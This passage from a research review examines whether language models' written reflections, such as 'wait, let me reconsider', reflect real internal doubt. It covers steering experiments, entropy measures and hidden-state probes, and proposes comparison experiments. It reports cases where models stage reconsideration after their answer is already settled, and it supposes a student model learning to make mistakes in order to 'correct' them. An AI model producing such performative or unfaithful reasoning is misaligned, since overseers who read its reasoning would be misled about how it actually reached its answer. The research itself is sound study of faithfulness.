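If a reflection influences the reasoning, something should usually change after it. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, tested this on 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for a word or phrase. The eleven recent models they tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, scored between 14.2% and 57.2%.

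The models often wrote that a candidate answer conflicted with a clue. Depending on the model, 33% to 67% of the texts that did so contained no effective revision afterwards. The models also dropped better interpretations after reaching them. Doubao 2.1 Pro did this in 653 of the 1,084 cases where it reached one.

This doesn't make the expressions of doubt false, since a person can see that an answer doesn't fit and still fail to think of a better one. In a further experiment, Guo and colleagues removed the earlier reasoning after a model had noted a conflict. The model then stuck to its wrong answer less often, but found the right one only slightly more often. So the doubt may have been accurate, and the earlier text may have kept it from having much effect.

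The eleven models are hard to compare because Guo and colleagues could study only the reasoning that each service displays. The displayed reasoning averaged 154 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.5 and about 19,200 for Kimi K3.

### Suppressing reflections from inside the model

In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of reflections by making a model write fewer of them. They split each chain of thought into paragraphs and used phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check" to identify reflections. As in *From Emergence to Control*, they then calculated the average difference between the hidden states for reflections and those for other text.

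A program subtracts a multiple of this difference from the hidden states, but only at the first token of each paragraph, where the model either starts to reflect or carries on. Changing the hidden states at every token damaged the text more. The table shows the effect of the strongest suppression, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy |
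|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, 8 billion | −48.5% | −1.8 points | −31.6% | −3.8 points |
| Distilled R1, 14 billion | −43.2% | −0.1 points | −32.2% | −2.2 points |
| QwQ-32B | −32.4% | −0.1 points | −20.9% | −0.3 points |

When reflection was weakened, the two larger models lost almost no accuracy on GSM8K, the easier test. On MATH-500, the distilled models' losses look small in percentage points but are more serious relative to their original error rates. The 14-billion-parameter model started with 8.6% wrong answers, so losing 2.2 points increased its errors by about a quarter. Many reflections therefore have no effect on whether the answer is right, but some do, and they seem to matter more on harder problems and in smaller models. Strengthening reflection gave little benefit. It more than doubled the length of the 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K solutions but raised its accuracy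 by only 0.2 points.

Suppressing reflections gives causal evidence about them as a group, but it can't show whether the expressions of doubt matter or only the calculations that follow them, because it removes both.

### Uncertainty before the word "wait"

Yan and colleagues also asked whether models reflect because they are uncertain. Their measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the next token,

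$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v),$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability that the model gives to token *v* at position *t*. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more options. In the 8-billion-parameter model's solutions to GSM8K problems, the average was 0.73 in paragraphs just before a reflection and 0.60 in other paragraphs. The difference is moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations, so there is a lot of overlap. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also measured entropy, but they averaged it over whole solutions, which can't show whether it rises just before a change of mind.

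Their other evidence is less convincing. They trained a classifier to predict from the reflection signal whether the final answer was correct. Given a random correct answer and a random wrong one, the classifier ranks the correct one higher 85% of the time for the 14-billion-parameter model, 77% for the 8-billion-parameter one, and only 56% for QwQ-32B. Guessing would give 50%. The classifier also uses the signal from the end of the reasoning, not from when the model starts to reflect. The results therefore show that the signal is related to correctness in two of the three models, but not what triggers a particular "wait".

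Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for what triggers the word "wait" inside the 8-billion-parameter distilled model. They decomposed its hidden states into 32,768 features, which are recurring patterns of activity, and picked the 50 that raised the probability of "wait" the most and the 50 that lowered it the most. Strengthening some of the features that lower this probability made the model restart, express uncertainty or wrap up its answer. Strengthening several of those that raise it only made the model write "wait wait wait". So some internal causes of "wait" are related to the course of the reasoning, but others seem to concern only the word. The examples of changed behaviour come from a single problem, so they don't show how common these effects are.

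Simple models trained on artificial data can acquire a similar signal. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) reports that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning led these models to encode uncertainty about their reasoning, in a way that resembles a consistency check. This supports the idea that a student can learn to connect words of doubt to a real internal state, though these models weren't trained on reflective texts.

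### Does the model already have its answer?

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far of the descriptive meaning. They trained classifiers to predict, from a model's hidden states partway through its reasoning, which of four options it would finally choose. If a classifier can confidently predict the choice from the start, the model has in effect already settled on its answer, and any later "wait, let me reconsider" looks like a performance.

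This often happens on easy questions. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times, although the classifier's confidence in its final choice was above 90% from the beginning. On the harder GPQA questions, the answer became readable to the classifier only gradually, at about the same pace as it emerged in the text.

Boppana and colleagues then counted changes of mind in R1's answers to MMLU questions. In 215 of 522 answers, the classifier's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout.

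| Per 1,000 steps | Confident throughout | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering | 15 | 33 |
| Sudden realisation | 4 | 9 |
| Backtracking | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 45 |

In the table, changes of mind were a little over twice as common per step in the less confident answers, and R1 still wrote them when its answer seemed settled. That is a much weaker pattern than the paper describes when it says they occur "almost exclusively" in answers with large shifts in internal confidence. Difficulty could explain part of the higher rate, as it could in *ReasoningFlow*, because harder questions probably produce both lower confidence and more hesitation.

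The timing of reconsiderations within an answer would be better evidence, but it was inconsistent. On MMLU, but not on GPQA, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps after a shift in the classifier's prediction as at other times. GPT-OSS tended to reconsider before the shifts, as if writing the words had helped to cause them. The results also changed substantially when the researchers used a different window or a different definition of a shift.

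Some of the confusion may arise because models use "wait" in different ways. *Oops, Wait* (2026) compares the position of each "wait" with the point at which the probability of the answer jumps. Before the jump, the word typically introduces another idea or extends the current one. After the jump, it typically introduces a check or a restatement, as in "Wait, but let me double-check". Averaging over both uses would hide a real connection between doubt and the first use. A check after the jump isn't necessarily unfaithful, because a solver can be confident in an answer and still check it.

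A classifier of this kind could show whether the student's discovery of its mistake in the price problem is genuine. If the classifier predicts 100 while the student is still writing 96, the discovery is faked. Boppana and colleagues didn't test this on a student trained on assembled texts. They used multiple-choice questions and models that learned to reflect in other ways.

### The missing comparison

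A literature search found no experiment that trains one copy of a model on assembled reflections and another on direct solutions, then compares their faithfulness. Several experiments come close. Kang and colleagues varied the amount of reflection in their training texts but measured only accuracy and correction. *OpenThoughts* (2025) removed the self-reflection from a set of training texts but reported only the resulting models' performance.

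*On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) measured faithfulness after different kinds of fine-tuning, none of which used reflective texts. On one set of algebra problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo's faithfulness score was 0.64 before fine-tuning and between 0.60 and 0.65 afterwards. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, one method raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.83 but faithfulness only from 0.30 to 0.35, so a model's answers can improve without its explanations becoming much more faithful.

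Kim and colleagues have a suitable pair of models from ASTRO, one trained on reflective texts and the other on direct solutions from the same search trees. A cleaner experiment would also match the amount of text, for example by giving the model trained on direct solutions a second correct solution to each problem. The starting model should have been trained on few reflections, or both copies may inherit the same behavior from it. A third copy could be trained on the same reflections moved to random steps.

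Student models copy how often they reflect from their training texts, so the number of reflections is not a useful measure of faithfulness. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-8B backtracked 11.9 times per thousand tokens before fine-tuning and 0.27 times after. Its training texts, written by Kimi K3, contained 0.23 backtracks per thousand tokens. A copy of the model trained on direct solutions would therefore write hardly any reflections to examine.

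Researchers could avoid this problem by inserting "Wait," into both copies' solutions, after wrong steps and after correct ones, and comparing how often each copy identifies the actual error and how often it reports an error that isn't there. This would test the descriptive meaning. To test the causal meaning, they could delete the reflections that the reflective copy writes by itself, let it continue from the same point many times, and measure how often it still reaches the correct answer. Replacing each reflection with a neutral sentence of the same length would show whether the reflection's content matters or only its length.

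Researchers could also compare the copies' first answers. If the reflective copy gives 96 first much more often than the direct copy, but both usually end with 100, the reflective copy has probably learned to make mistakes so it can correct them. Reading the final answer from its hidden states would help confirm this.

Hint tests work on both copies without any insertion, but they need a lot of questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between mentioning the hint 40% and 50% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need nearly 400 changed answers from each copy. If a hint changes one answer in ten, they need nearly 4,000 questions with hints per copy. They also need to train each copy several times, because two training runs on the same texts can differ by chance.
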